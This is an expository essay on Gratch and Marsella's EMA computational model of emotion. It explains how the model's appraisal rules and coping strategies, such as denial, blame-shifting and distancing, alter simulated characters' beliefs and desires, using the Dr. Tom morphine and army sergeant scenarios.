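# Emotion-focused coping in the EMA model, and whether it involves representing one's own mental states

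## What does it mean for an agent to cope by changing its own mind?

Emotion-focused coping is a term from psychology for dealing with an unpleasant emotion by changing one's own view of a situation instead of the situation itself. An experiment published in 1970 gives a clean case. In the Berkeley laboratory of the psychologist Richard Lazarus, a researcher named Folkins had volunteers wait for an electric shock. A sign told some of them to expect it in 30 seconds, others in a minute, and others in several minutes. According to Lazarus (1991), in *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, stress ran highest in the shortest wait and lower in waits of three or five minutes. Interviews afterwards pointed to the reason: people with time to think had started telling themselves that an academic researcher would not really dare to injure them. They had no new evidence for this. They had come to think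 the harm less likely, and they felt better for it. (No shock ever came, as it happens, but they had no way of knowing that.)

Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella built EMA (EMotion and Adaptation), a computer model of emotion, at the University of Southern California. It can produce much the same change in a simulated character. When a character fears an outcome it can do little about, the program may lower the character's stored estimate of its likelihood, and the character's fear drops too. Both the human and the artificial case raise the question of whether an agent that changes its mind in this way has to represent its own mind.

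### Appraisal and coping in Lazarus's theory

In the 1950s Lazarus and his colleagues kept finding that the same task under the same stressful conditions made some people perform worse and others better, and left others unaffected. Lazarus came to explain these differences by appraisal, a person's evaluation of what an encounter means for his or her own well-being. In their 1990 handbook chapter *Emotion and Adaptation*, Smith and Lazarus distinguish appraisal from knowledge. A patient and a statistician can agree about a survival rate, but only the patient's life is at stake. On this theory, knowledge produces no emotion until a person evaluates it against what he or she wants.

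Smith and Lazarus divide the evaluation into two parts. In primary appraisal, a person judges whether the encounter affects anything they care about, and whether it helps or thwarts what they want. In secondary appraisal, they judge who deserves the credit or blame, whether they can do anything about the situation, whether they could adjust to it emotionally if not, and whether it is likely to get better or worse whatever they do. Different answers produce different emotions. A harm for which someone else is to blame makes a person angry, while a harm they doubt they could bear makes them anxious. Smith and Lazarus hold that a given appraisal always produces the emotion tied to it, and they regard this link as biologically fixed. The appraisal itself can change, and coping works by changing it.

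Coping can change an emotion in two ways. *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions* (Lazarus, 1993) illustrates problem-focused coping with a neighbour's tree that drops leaves on the lawn. Persuading the neighbour to do something about the tree removes the cause of the annoyance. Emotion-focused coping leaves the situation as it is and changes what the person believes about it. Someone stung by a spouse's demeaning remark may decide that the spouse was ill or having trouble at work and meant nothing by it. They then no longer believe there is an offence to be angry about.

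Lazarus had experimental grounds for thinking that interpretation matters this much. In the 1960s his group showed people distressing films, including a safety film in which woodworkers suffer bloody accidents, and recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. Before the film, some viewers heard one of three recorded passages. The first denied the harm (the accidents were staged), the second encouraged detachment (the film is there to teach safe working), and the third dwelt on the suffering. Viewers who heard the first or second passage showed markedly less stress than those who heard none, and viewers who heard the third showed more. This is good evidence that changing an interpretation lowers distress, but weaker evidence about coping, because the experimenters supplied the interpretation. Folkins's volunteers came up with their own, so that study bears more directly on coping, although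 the evidence for what they were thinking is largely what they said about it.

Smith and Lazarus count relaxation and exercise as emotion-focused coping because these calm the body without changing what the situation means to the person. EMA has no body to calm, so its emotion-focused coping always changes the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or attention. From here on, "emotion-focused coping" refers only to changes of this kind.

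Smith and Lazarus hold that emotion-focused coping is not inherently less adaptive than action, and that people need both. When nothing can be done, giving up a goal or seeing a loss differently may be the only adjustment left. People's choice between the two seems to depend on the circumstances. Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues (1986), in *Dynamics of a stressful encounter*, followed a sample of adults through stressful episodes in their daily lives and found that how they coped varied with what was at stake and with the options they saw for dealing with it.

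The boundary between problem-focused and emotion-focused coping is blurred. *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* (Gratch and Marsella, 2004) observes that a person can form an intention, feel better at once, and never act on it. For example, someone who resolves on Sunday night to see a doctor may sleep better for having decided, even if they don't call on Monday. The plan is meant to change the person's situation, but forming it also changes how they feel. *EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) no longer uses the distinction to organise the model, and instead sorts coping strategies by whether they alter attention, beliefs, desires or intentions. That division is more useful for the question here because it identifies what changes.

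### What EMA is and where it came from

Gratch worked at the university's Institute for Creative Technologies and Marsella at its Information Sciences Institute. They wanted to give emotions to virtual humans, software characters that look and behave like people and talk with real people in a simulated scene. The main application was a US Army training system called the Mission Rehearsal Exercise. In it, a trainee officer on a peacekeeping mission finds that one of the platoon's vehicles has collided with a civilian car and a boy is badly hurt. The trainee must talk to a sergeant, a medic and the boy's mother, who appear life-sized on a screen thirty feet wide, and decide what to do.

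This kind of training needs characters who react. An officer has to notice when subordinates are under stress and weigh their advice accordingly, and Gratch and Marsella had heard of simulations without such feedback in which trainees casually ordered whole units to sacrifice themselves. In their own early trials, slow speech-processing software sometimes left a character silent for a long time after a question. Trainees took the silence for emotional turmoil and wondered what the character was keeping from them. So we can't tell what is going on inside a character from how convincing it looks.

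The model developed in stages, and three publications mark them.

The earliest is Marsella and Gratch (2002), *Modeling the influence of emotion on belief for virtual training simulations*, a conference paper that describes a preliminary model of emotion-focused coping, not yet called EMA. In its example, the lieutenant asks the sergeant what happened at the accident, and the question brings the sergeant's distress to the fore. The program then proposes three responses: make amends, accept responsibility, or shift the blame. If it selects shifting the blame, it records a new belief that the mother caused the collision and reevaluates the accident, and the sergeant becomes angry at her. Marsella and Gratch note that a sergeant might instead only pretend to blame the mother, to placate a superior. A rule that left the beliefs unchanged would produce this, they write, but they had not added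 one, so the sergeant's belief really does change in their model. The program could alter only beliefs that perception or talk with teammates had not already fixed, so the sergeant could not simply decide that the boy was well.

The 2004 article gives the full design. Gratch and Marsella named the model after Lazarus's 1991 book *Emotion and Adaptation*, and believed it was the first computational account of coping. They replaced the accident with a vignette inspired by an interactive drama that Marsella and others had made to teach coping strategies to parents of children with cancer. Dr. Tom, an oncologist, is treating Jimmy, an eleven-year-old with inoperable cancer whose extreme pain can be relieved only by large doses of morphine. Dr. Tom believes that morphine may hasten death, and he values prolonging life above everything else. Gratch and Marsella note that some studies contradict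 this belief, but the model uses only what Dr. Tom believes. A human participant plays Jimmy's mother. When she approves the treatment, the program raises its estimate of the probability that morphine will hasten Jimmy's death to 90 percent, and Dr. Tom becomes distressed and angry with her.

One way Dr. Tom can then cope is denial. If the program selects it, it lowers the stored likelihood that the morphine will hasten death. EMA calculates the strength of an emotion partly from that likelihood, so his fear and anger weaken even though he has examined no patient and read no study in the meantime. He is in the same position as Folkins's volunteers, except that we can inspect every step in his case.

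By 2009 Marsella and Gratch had added further strategies, including some that direct attention towards or away from a troubling fact, and a measure of how unexpected an event is. They also changed their test case from a moral dilemma to an actor's reaction to a pigeon that flew in through a window during filming. They used EMA to reproduce the likely course of that reaction over 2.6 seconds, from surprise and fear to concern for the bird. The strategy that was denial in Dr. Tom's case now appears as wishful thinking, but the operation at the centre of the puzzle is much the same. The program lowers the probability of an undesirable outcome, or raises that of a desirable one, and gives this strategy priority when the agent has little control over the outcome.

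### A belief about morphine and a belief about a belief

Two sentences bring out what is at issue.

"Morphine hastens death."

"I believe that morphine hastens death."

The first sentence expresses a first-order state, which is a mental state about something other than the thinker's own mental states. In this case, it is about a drug and what the drug does to patients. The second sentence expresses a metarepresentation, which is a representation of a representation as such. It is about a belief and the person who has it. One sentence can be true when the other is false. If morphine turns out to be harmless, the first sentence is false, but the second is still true of any doctor who has not found out.

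Representing a belief "as such" means representing it as a belief, that is, as something an agent holds about the world and might be wrong about. A process can move, copy or alter a belief without doing this, just as a mover can carry a portrait downstairs while thinking of it only as a flat, heavy object and not as a picture of someone. Thoughts about other people's beliefs are also metarepresentations, but the ones that matter for coping are about the agent's own beliefs.

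The distinction bears on consciousness because, according to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if its subject represents itself, in a suitable way, as being in that state. On these theories, a doctor's belief about morphine could guide their decisions and contribute to their fears without being conscious. An agent with only first-order states would have no conscious states, however many it had and however well they were organised.

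People can change their minds by thinking about the situation or about their own mental states. A volunteer in Folkins's experiment who thinks "he wouldn't dare" is thinking about the researcher. Another who thinks "I'm frightening myself, I should stop believing this" is thinking about their own state of mind. Both may end up calmer, and Lazarus's theory is compatible with either kind of thought. Smith and Lazarus stress that appraisal can be automatic and unconscious, which is at least a reason not to assume that people must monitor their beliefs whenever their emotions change.

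The published descriptions of EMA can also be read either way. Gratch and Marsella phrase Dr. Tom's denial as "well, sometimes morphine doesn't hasten death", which is a claim about morphine rather than his own mind. Yet they also describe denial as something one does "to oneself", call EMA's working memory an explicit representation of the agent's current mental state, and suggest that coping includes "meta-level control" of belief revision. Taken literally, these phrases imply that the program represents its own mind. But they may equally be the designers' descriptions of the program, in terms the program itself cannot use.

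To relieve Dr. Tom's simulated fear, EMA lowers the stored probability that morphine will hasten a boy's death. Dr. Tom's plans and emotions depend on that number, so there is a fair case for calling it part of a first-order belief. That leaves open whether anything in EMA represents it as a belief, and as Dr. Tom's own, or whether the program only alters a value.

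## What does EMA store, and how does it derive an emotion from it?

The probability that morphine will hasten Jimmy's death is one entry in a record that Gratch and Marsella call the causal interpretation. This record is EMA's working memory. The program computes all of a character's emotions from it, so changing one entry can calm the character down.

### The causal interpretation

The record has three parts. The causal history lists actions that, from the character's point of view, have already happened, such as the mother's approval of the treatment. The current state lists what is true or false now, for example that Jimmy is still suffering. The future plans list actions that the character or others may take, and their likely results. The program stores facts and results as propositions, statements that can be true or false, under labels like "Death Hastened".

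Gratch and Marsella took this format from AI planning software, which finds sequences of actions that lead to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the conditions it makes true or false. The precondition for giving morphine is that the mother has approved it, and the effects are that Jimmy's suffering ends and he dies sooner.

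Two kinds of link connect actions. A causal link runs from an effect to a precondition it satisfies, as when the mother's approval makes it possible to give the morphine. A threat runs from an effect to something it would undo. In Marsella and Gratch's pigeon simulation, the bird can attack only if it is approaching. Hitting it with an umbrella would stop it approaching, so EMA records the blow as a threat to the attack.

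EMA then attaches values to the propositions and actions. The examples below come from Dr. Tom's record just after the mother approves the morphine.

| Value | What it belongs to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, from −100 to 100 | A proposition, for a particular agent | Death hastened: −100 for Dr. Tom, −20 for Jimmy |
| Probability | A proposition or an action | Death hastened: 90%. Give morphine: 100% |
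| Belief | A proposition about the current state | Morphine approved: true |
| Intention to do something | An action | Give morphine: yes |
| Intention that something be so | A proposition | End suffering: yes. Death hastened: no |
| Responsibility | An action | Approve treatment: Jimmy's mother |

"Belief" here means only a commitment to the truth or falsity of a proposition about the present. Dr. Tom's view that the morphine will hasten death concerns the future, so it appears in the diagrams only as a probability, with no true-or-false belief beside it. Gratch and Marsella treat probabilities as degrees of belief, so it is still reasonable to say he believes it to a degree of 90 percent, but the entry itself is a number attached to the proposition "Death Hastened".

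EMA keeps intentions separate from preferences, so a character can work towards something it would rather not bring about. Dr. Tom intends to give the morphine because he has agreed to relieve Jimmy's pain. He expects that Jimmy will die sooner as a result, but he does not intend it.

The record also contains the agent's estimates of other agents' preferences, which may be wrong. In Dr. Tom's record, Jimmy minds an earlier death much less than Dr. Tom does (−20 against −100) and cares far more about the end of his pain (100 against 20). In the 2004 version, only preferences could differ from one agent's point of view to another's, so Dr. Tom could not think death likely while representing Jimmy as thinking it unlikely. Gratch and Marsella list this as a limitation and write that a full treatment of social emotions would also need other agents' beliefs and intentions. The 2009 version partly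 addressed this by storing probabilities for what other agents intend.

Every value in the table belongs to a proposition about the situation or to an action, and none belongs to another value. This matters for whether any of these records are about the character's own mind. The closest to an exception is in the 2009 version, where Marsella and Gratch give each action a probability that an agent intends it. They introduced it mainly to handle uncertainty about other people, such as someone who has kept only half of their past promises. But the character's own actions also have this probability, and it is 1 once the simulated actor has decided to hit the pigeon.

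### Where the numbers come from

The designers typed in some of the numbers. Dr. Tom's −100 is a constant in the file that describes his world, and EMA has no account of how he came to care so much about prolonging life. The program calculates many of the others. In a technical report that accompanies the 2004 article, Gratch and Marsella, in *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, set out the rules. For an effect of an action that nobody has started yet, the rule is:

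P(effect) = P(effect if someone performs the action) × P(the agent intends the action) × P(all preconditions hold)

For simplicity, the program treats preconditions as independent and multiplies their probabilities. Because of the middle term, a character's own intention affects its forecast. If Dr. Tom dropped his intention to give morphine, the program would lower the probability that the morphine will hasten Jimmy's death, even though the drug's effects would be the same.

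EMA derives a goal's probability from the action that would achieve it. If another action threatens the goal, EMA also accounts for the chance that the threat never materialises and the chance of repairing the plan if it does. It gives every past event in the causal history a probability of 1, which Gratch and Marsella call overly simplistic. A character therefore can't hope that a friend escaped yesterday's disaster, because hope in EMA concerns only the future.

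Some propositions matter only because of what they lead to. Dr. Tom doesn't object to a mother's approval in itself, but it could lead to something he dreads. EMA gives such a proposition a derived utility. It multiplies the utility of each end the proposition affects by how much the proposition would raise that end's probability, then adds the results. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of approval, and a 90 percent chance of each effect if Dr. Tom gives the drug. Approval would then raise the probability of both effects from 22.5 to 90 percent, a rise of 67.5 points. The two effects have utilities of −100 and 20 for him, which total −80, so the derived utility of approval is −54. The article's diagrams show −50 instead of −54 and 25 percent instead of 22.5, so they seem to use rounded figures.

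### Appraisal as pattern matching

EMA then appraises the record, creating an appraisal frame for each proposition that matters to some agent. A frame is a small data structure that holds the results of the appraisal from one agent's point of view. In the 2004 version, a proposition could have several frames, one for each thing that would help or hinder it. Dr. Tom could therefore have both hope and fear about the same goal, whereas a standard expected utility calculation would average them into a single number.

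Marsella and Gratch list eight appraisal variables in the 2009 version. Relevance is whether the proposition has any utility, positive or negative, for some agent. The 2004 program ignored utilities between -1 and 1 to save computing time. Perspective is whose point of view the frame takes. Desirability is how good or bad the proposition is for that agent, either in itself or through its consequences. Likelihood is the proposition's probability, which is 0 or 1 for anything past or present.

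Expectedness is low only when a change has no known cause, like the sudden noise of a pigeon hitting a window. EMA does not treat an event as surprising just because the agent had judged it improbable. An EMA character with the draw already in its plans would not be surprised to win the lottery, though a person would be. Causal attribution records who deserves credit or blame. In 2004, EMA always assigned this to whoever carried out the action. By 2009, it could also depend on whether they intended the outcome, foresaw it, or were coerced.

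The other two variables, controllability and changeability, concern whether the outcome could still be altered. Controllability is how far the agent could alter the outcome through its own actions. The 2004 program searched the actions already in the record for those that would reverse or prevent the outcome, and used the likelihood of the most promising one. Changeability is whether somebody or something else could alter the outcome.

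Appraisal in EMA involves no deliberation. EMA runs on Soar, a general architecture for modelling human thought associated with the computer scientist Allen Newell. Soar's slower processes, called cognitive operators, include updating a belief, adding a step to a plan, interpreting a remark and starting an action. Several operators may be candidates at once, but Soar carries them out one at a time, at about 50 milliseconds each. Its faster processes, called elaboration rules, fire automatically and in parallel whenever their conditions match something in memory. EMA uses operators for planning and dialogue, and elaboration rules for appraisal.

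When an elaboration rule's conditions stop matching, Soar withdraws whatever the rule had added, much as a spreadsheet updates a total when a figure it depends on changes. After the program lowers a probability, it needs no extra step to make Dr. Tom less afraid, because a new frame replaces the old one.

Appraisal rules add and remove frames, but they do not change the probabilities, utilities, beliefs or intentions they read from the causal interpretation. Marsella and Gratch describe the frames as a continuously updated "affective summary" of that interpretation. Only perception, inference or coping can change a character's view of its situation, and the appraisal rules then update the frames to match.

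In the 2004 version of EMA, Gratch and Marsella define an event as a physical action that helps or hinders something with utility for some agent. They acknowledge that this means EMA can't appraise mental acts, so a character can be upset by the results of a bad decision but can't regret the decision itself.

Marsella and Gratch designed EMA to use a single automatic appraisal process, but researchers disagree about whether people appraise events this way. Klaus Scherer holds that people make several appraisal checks in a fixed order, and Smith and Kirby hold that a quick process based on memory runs alongside a slower one based on reasoning. Marsella and Gratch reply that one fast process is enough, because the thinking that feeds it can be quick or slow. Their pigeon simulation produces a plausible series of emotions this way, but they took some of its timings from the video they were trying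 to explain, and they concede that all three kinds of model are hard to falsify. The simulation therefore gives little reason to prefer their account of human appraisal to its rivals.

### From appraisal to emotion

EMA assigns emotions to a frame by matching its values against a short list of patterns.

| Emotion | Pattern in 2004 | Pattern in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | Desirable but not certain | Same |
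| Joy | Desirable and certain | Same |
| Fear | Undesirable but not certain | Same |
| Distress | Undesirable and certain | Same, with the label "sadness" |
| Anger | Undesirable, and some agent is to blame | Undesirable, another agent is to blame, and controllability is not low |
| Guilt | Undesirable for another agent, and the character is to blame | Same |

The 2009 version also includes surprise, which it assigns to anything with low expectedness. One frame can match several patterns, so the same prospect can make a character both afraid and angry.

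The 2004 article gives one rule for how strong an emotion is:

intensity = |desirability × likelihood|

The vertical bars mean the program ignores the minus sign, so an outcome with a desirability of −100 and a probability of one half produces a fear of 50. For guilt, the program uses the outcome's desirability to the other agent, so a character feels guilty in proportion to how much it thinks the victim minds the harm, even if the character minds it very little.

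For a prospect that might not come about, the program reverses the sign of the utility and uses the chance that it fails. A 75 percent chance of escaping something worth −50 is therefore a hope of 37.5. (The technical report prints the chance of success at this point in its rule, but the worked figures in the article use the chance of failure, which makes better sense.)

Marsella and Gratch changed the rule for anger after testing the model against people's reports of their own emotions. In the pigeon simulation, the actor at first has no good way to stop the attack because she is too close to the bird to swing her umbrella, so controllability is low and the model labels the frame as fear. Once she backs away, she has room to strike, and the same threat makes her angry. Later, when the pigeon gets caught in another actor's hair and may be hurt, the new rule makes her angry again, because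 the harm is undesirable and she can do something about it. On the video she looks more concerned than angry, and Marsella and Gratch count the mismatch as a failure of the model.

The program's emotion words are convenient for choosing a facial expression, but the values in the frame determine how the character copes. The character would cope in the same way if the designers renamed fear "type 3".

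### How one frame comes to drive coping

A character with a detailed record has many frames at once, and the program selects one by following the cognitive operators. Whenever an operator reads or changes part of the causal interpretation, the frames attached to that part come into focus. Suppose someone asks Dr. Tom what he is going to do for the cancer patient. To interpret the question, the program has to find the entry for the patient and the actions that affect him, which brings Dr. Tom's feelings about Jimmy and the morphine into focus without a separate decision to dwell on them.

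The program then adjusts the result for the character's mood. It separately totals the intensities of all the character's hopes, all its fears, and so on, whether or not they are in focus, and passes each total through an S-shaped function to get a number between 0 and 1. These numbers are the character's mood, which changes more slowly than any one emotion because it draws on the whole record. The program adds the mood number for the matching emotion to each frame in focus, which slightly strengthens an anxious character's fears or a hopeful character's hopes.

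The frame with the highest adjusted intensity determines the character's expression and its next coping response. In the 2004 version, the intensity also had to exceed a preset threshold, so that trivial worries did not set off coping. In Gratch and Marsella's example of how mood works, an event arouses hope and fear equally, and mood breaks the tie. Mood may do little more than break ties, because the intensities in Dr. Tom's case run up to 100, and unless the program rescales them, adding a number no greater than 1 will rarely change which frame has the highest intensity.

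### Dr. Tom before he copes

At the start of the scenario, Jimmy is certainly in pain, and Dr. Tom finds this undesirable (−20). By the rule, Dr. Tom's distress is 20. The program also appraises the situation from Jimmy's point of view and calculates a distress of 100. This second figure is part of Dr. Tom's picture of Jimmy and doesn't directly affect Dr. Tom's own mood or expression.

Jimmy's mother asks Dr. Tom to relieve the pain. The program adds the end of Jimmy's suffering as a future goal, with a starting probability of 95 percent, and Dr. Tom agrees to pursue it. The planner then searches for a way to achieve the goal and finds only morphine. Morphine needs the mother's approval, which Dr. Tom thinks she is unlikely to give, so the chance of relieving the pain falls to 25 percent in the diagram for this stage. (The article's text says 80 percent at one point, but the emotions in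 the diagram follow from 25.)

Dr. Tom now has a hope of intensity 5 that Jimmy's suffering will end (20 × 25%), a fear of intensity 25 that morphine will hasten Jimmy's death (100 × 25%), and a hope of intensity 37.5 that the mother will refuse (50 × 75%). The last is the strongest, so he is carrying out a plan while hoping that it fails. Gratch and Marsella point out that this can lead him to try to talk her out of agreeing.

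She approves. The program records her approval in the causal history under her name and marks "Morphine Approved" as true. The precondition now holds and Dr. Tom still intends to give the drug, so the only uncertainty left is whether the drug will have its effects, and the likelihood of both rises to 90 percent. His hope that she would refuse disappears because its conditions no longer match anything in the record.

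The frame for Jimmy's hastened death now has a desirability of −100 and a likelihood of 90 percent, which gives Dr. Tom a fear of 90. It also gives him an anger of 90 at himself, because the 2004 version blames whoever performs the action and he is the one who will give the morphine. The same frame gives him a guilt of 18, from the −20 that he attributes to Jimmy. His anger at the mother comes from the frame for her approval, which has a derived utility of −50 and is certain, so his anger at her and his distress are both 50.

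Under the 2009 rules, anger requires someone else to blame, so Dr. Tom's anger at himself would disappear. Anger also requires some control over the outcome, and the diagram contains no action by which he could reverse the mother's approval. His anger at her would probably disappear too, leaving only sadness. His fear of 90 would stay, since the pattern for fear is the same in both versions.

The morphine also has a 90 percent chance of ending Jimmy's pain, which gives Dr. Tom a hope of 18. But when an operator next touches the plan to give the drug, the frame for Jimmy's death has by far the highest intensity, so Dr. Tom copes with that one. The program can reduce his fear by changing either of the two numbers that produce it, the −100 or the 90 percent probability. Denial changes the probability.

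## What does each coping strategy change in the agent?

In EMA, appraisal calculates an emotion from the contents of the causal interpretation. To respond to that emotion, coping works back through the calculation to find contents to change, which is why Gratch and Marsella call coping the inverse of appraisal.

The program can reduce fear by changing the utility or the probability of the outcome. Guilt also depends on who is responsible, so the program can relieve it by reassigning responsibility. The program can also give the character a new intention, such as finding a safer drug, which would lower the probability of harm by changing what happens to Jimmy. Problem-focused and emotion-focused coping therefore both begin with a change to the same record in EMA. They differ in whether anything outside the record changes afterwards.

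Psychologists mostly study coping as a response to stress, but Gratch and Marsella extend it to pleasant emotions. In their example, a child who wants a toy might take a job after school to pay for it, wish that a relative would give it to him, ask his parents, or drop other activities so that he can earn more. People respond to threats in much the same ways. But in practice, nearly all of EMA's strategies for changing beliefs and desires are responses to something bad.

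### Five steps from an emotion to a response

In the 2004 version, the program first looks for an opportunity to cope, which arises only when a cognitive operator touches a problem. Each time an operator runs, the program creates a data structure called a coping elicitation frame. The frame lists who or what prompted the operator, which entries in the record the operator touched, and the strongest pleasant and unpleasant appraisals attached to each entry. If someone mentions giving morphine, for example, the strongest unpleasant appraisal is Dr. Tom's fear of hastening death, and the strongest pleasant one is his hope of ending the pain. Coping begins only if the strongest appraisal exceeds the threshold.

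The program then adds social facts to the frame, such as who outranks whom and who might be responsible for what happened. These facts matter little for Dr. Tom but a great deal for the sergeant at the accident.

In the third step, the program proposes strategies, each with conditions for its use and a loosely stated effect. The planning strategy, for instance, applies when the strongest appraisal is a threat to a goal. Its effect is that something must change to overcome the threat, without specifying what.

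In the fourth step, the program searches the record for entries that would produce the effect if changed, and ranks them by how much each change would improve the appraisal. To deal with the threat from morphine, it could add an action that reverses the harm (called a "white knight" in planning research) or drop Dr. Tom's intention to give the drug. For denial, it looks for a probability to lower.

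Finally, the program applies the preferred strategy, then any others that still fit the situation, one at a time, as long as their changes don't conflict. For example, Dr. Tom could resign himself to Jimmy's death and also come to care more about ending Jimmy's pain. Gratch and Marsella hope that combining a few simple strategies will produce complex behaviour.

The 2002 version is simpler. When an event or a question brings a concern into focus, the program matches strategies to it and carries one out. It chooses among them based on personality traits that the designers assigned to the character, a method Marsella and Gratch call crude. Later versions choose mainly based on how much control the character has.

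### How control affects the choice

By 2009, Marsella and Gratch were describing coping as a "sequential gate-keeper" for cognitive operators. At any moment, a character could do several things, such as look towards a noise, run away, extend a plan or drop an intention. Coping selects the operation that suits the current appraisal and blocks the others. On this description, the selected operator, rather than coping itself, makes any change in the agent.

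The description fits some strategies better than others. Marsella and Gratch list operators for updating a plan and for adding or dropping an intention or a commitment to the truth of a proposition. They list none for changing a utility or a probability, which is what distancing and wishful thinking do, so it is unclear which operator the gatekeeper allows when Dr. Tom engages in denial.

If the character has a lot of control over the outcome, the program favors acting, planning or gathering information. If the outcome may well change without the character's help, it favors waiting. If the character has little control and the outcome is unlikely to change on its own, it favors emotion-focused strategies. Gratch and Marsella took the idea from psychological studies in which people who saw a bad event as controllable made plans to reverse it, while people who saw it as uncontrollable turned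 to escape or resignation.

*Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans*, a 2004 conference paper by Gratch and Marsella, gives a small example. A character's only goal is to have company, and its only friend has just moved away. The record also contains an action, joining a club, that would restore the goal. Coping can form an intention to join, and the planner then works out how. Alternatively, the character can give up on company, decide that company matters less, or change its mind about who is to blame. Under the selection rules, the character prefers these last three responses if there is no club to join and no other change in prospect.

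The program can misjudge how much control a character has. Dr. Tom's record contains no antidote, so by EMA's measure he has almost no control over whether the morphine hastens Jimmy's death. Yet he is the one who will give it, and he could refuse. Refusing is not an action with effects of its own in the record, so the measure misses it, although the 2004 program can still find this option in its fourth step. (The technical report by Gratch and Marsella has a different rule, which sets coping potential to the probability of whatever brings a state about. That makes sense for a goal. For Jimmy's death, it would give Dr. Tom more control the more certain the harm became.)

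By 2009 the model had twelve strategies, up from six in the main 2004 article. Five of the twelve mostly concern what the character will do in the world:

- Planning forms an intention to perform an action that would improve a bad outcome.
- Seeking instrumental support forms an intention to get someone else to perform the action, which leads the character to make a request or give an order.
- Making amends forms an intention to reverse a harm the character has caused.
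- Procrastination defers an intention in the hope that circumstances will change.
- Avoidance gets the character away from a looming threat without dealing with it. The designers have to specify in advance which actions avoid which threats.

The other seven alter the character's beliefs, desires, intentions or attention.

| Strategy | When the program prefers it (2009) | Value it changes | Effect on the next appraisal |
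|---|---|---|---|
| Wishful thinking (in 2004, denial) | Low control | Probability of a future outcome | A dreaded outcome seems less likely, or a hoped-for one more likely |
| Shifting responsibility | Low control, and another agent contributed to the event | Who is responsible | Blame or credit moves, so the kind of emotion may change |
| Distancing, or mental disengagement | Low control over a threatened goal | Utility of the goal | The goal matters less, so emotions about it weaken |
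| Positive reinterpretation | Low control, and the bad event has a good side effect | Utility of the side effect | Hope or joy about the side effect grows |
| Resignation (in 2004, acceptance) | Little control over a goal | Intention to achieve the goal | The goal comes into focus less often |
| Suppressing information | Low control, or the facts are already clear | Intention not to monitor a state | The character no longer checks the state |
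| Seeking information | High control, and the state is uncertain or changed unexpectedly | Intention to monitor a state | What the character observes may raise or lower the emotion |

### Changing a probability

Dr. Tom's denial is an example of the first strategy. The 2004 program proposes denial whenever the strongest appraisal in the frame is negative, and his strongest is fear, with an intensity of 90. The program then searches for a cause of the fear whose probability it can lower.

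The probability of Jimmy's earlier death depends on three factors. Two are already certain, because Jimmy's mother has approved the treatment and Dr. Tom intends to go ahead. Denial lowers Dr. Tom's estimate of the third, the chance that morphine will hasten Jimmy's death if given, and leaves the other two unchanged.

Gratch and Marsella don't state the new probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the program lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8. The intensity rule then gives:

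before denial: |−100 × 0.9| = 90

after denial: |−100 × 0.8| = 80

The program makes one change, and the appraisal rules then recalculate his emotions. His fear has dropped by 10. His anger at himself comes from the same two numbers, so it also drops from 90 to 80, and his guilt falls from 18 to 16. Even his anger at the mother weakens, because it depends on how much harm her approval leads to, and that figure goes from −54 to −46.5 under the rule for derived utility. His hope of ending Jimmy's pain stays at 18 because it rests on a separate probability.

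Denial can also affect what Dr. Tom does. Gratch and Marsella point out that the planner may not address a threat once it seems unlikely. If a drug that protected Jimmy's breathing became available, Dr. Tom, deep in denial, might see no need for it.

Psychologists use the term "denial" more broadly than EMA does. A bereaved person, for example, may refuse to accept that a death has happened. EMA treats the past and present as certain, so its denial strategy applies almost only to the future. The 2009 version, wishful thinking, still concerns pending outcomes, but the agent can also assume that some other event or person will intervene to improve matters. Dr. Tom might come to expect that a specialist will call with a better treatment.

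### Changing who is responsible

The 2002 accident scene shows how the program can shift blame. Before the lieutenant arrives, the sergeant's record lists the squads driving to the assembly area, the mother driving into the same intersection, and the collision, but it doesn't assign responsibility to anyone. The sergeant therefore feels no guilt or anger about the collision, but his distress over the boy's critical injuries is 59.3.

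The lieutenant asks what happened. The question matches all three events, and the program collects the social facts. The lieutenant is the sergeant's superior. Both drivers are indirectly responsible, since the collision required both vehicles to be in the intersection. The sergeant is potentially responsible too, because he commands one of the drivers.

Three strategies fit these facts. To make amends, the program works back from the boy's injuries to an action that would undo them, and forms an intention to have him treated at a hospital. If the sergeant accepts responsibility, the program records that he caused the accident. He then feels guilty and expects the lieutenant and the mother to be angry with him. The third strategy, shifting the blame, applies when a superior asks about an event for which the character may be responsible but so may someone else. If the sergeant blames the mother,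 he becomes angry at her and infers that the lieutenant will be angry at her too, and that she should feel guilty.

In their introduction, Marsella and Gratch describe the sergeant's anger as a way of dealing with guilt. In the worked example, however, he has no guilt about the collision because nobody has yet assigned blame. Shifting the blame prevents the guilt from arising.

Guilt gives way to anger when a character already blames itself. Dr. Tom blames himself in the 2004 version, and Gratch and Marsella suggest he could decide that Jimmy's mother has taken responsibility for giving the morphine. Under the 2004 rules, his guilt of 18 would then disappear, and his anger of 90 at himself would shift to her.

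Oddly, this strategy doesn't change the utility or probability of the harm, so by the intensity rule the sergeant would be as distressed about the boy as before. He would also feel equally strong anger at someone else.

The program favors shifting responsibility when controllability is low, but the 2009 rules assign anger only when controllability is not low. So when the program most favors blaming someone else, the character should end up sad instead of angry. If the 2009 program treated the hospital as giving the sergeant a fair degree of control, he could still get angry at the mother, but the program would then rank making amends above blaming her.

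The change of belief also affects what the sergeant says and does. In the full training system, he may tell the lieutenant that "she rammed into us" instead of saying there was an accident, and he shakes his head and waves a hand dismissively towards the driver. The 2002 program can show anger on his face as part of the strategy before the new belief has made him angry, so an observer who inferred from his glare that he was angry would briefly be wrong.

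### Changing what matters

Fear also depends on how much the character cares about the outcome. Distancing, which the 2004 version calls mental disengagement, lowers the utility of something the character wants and may not get. Suppose the program changed the outcome's utility for Dr. Tom from −100 to −80. With the probability still at 90 percent, his fear would fall from 90 to 72.

Denial and distancing can reduce Dr. Tom's fear by the same amount, but they change different things. Denial changes only his belief about what one drug does, so if another treatment also threatened to shorten Jimmy's life, he would fear it as much as ever. Distancing lowers the utility of the outcome itself, so he would care less about Jimmy's earlier death whatever caused it. Distancing can also lead a character to drop its plans, since it has less reason to carry them out.

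The 2004 and 2009 versions of distancing differ in scope. In the 2004 example, the doctor lowers the utility of every state associated with giving morphine, good or bad, so his hope of ending the pain would weaken along with his fear. The 2009 version describes distancing only from the threatened goal.

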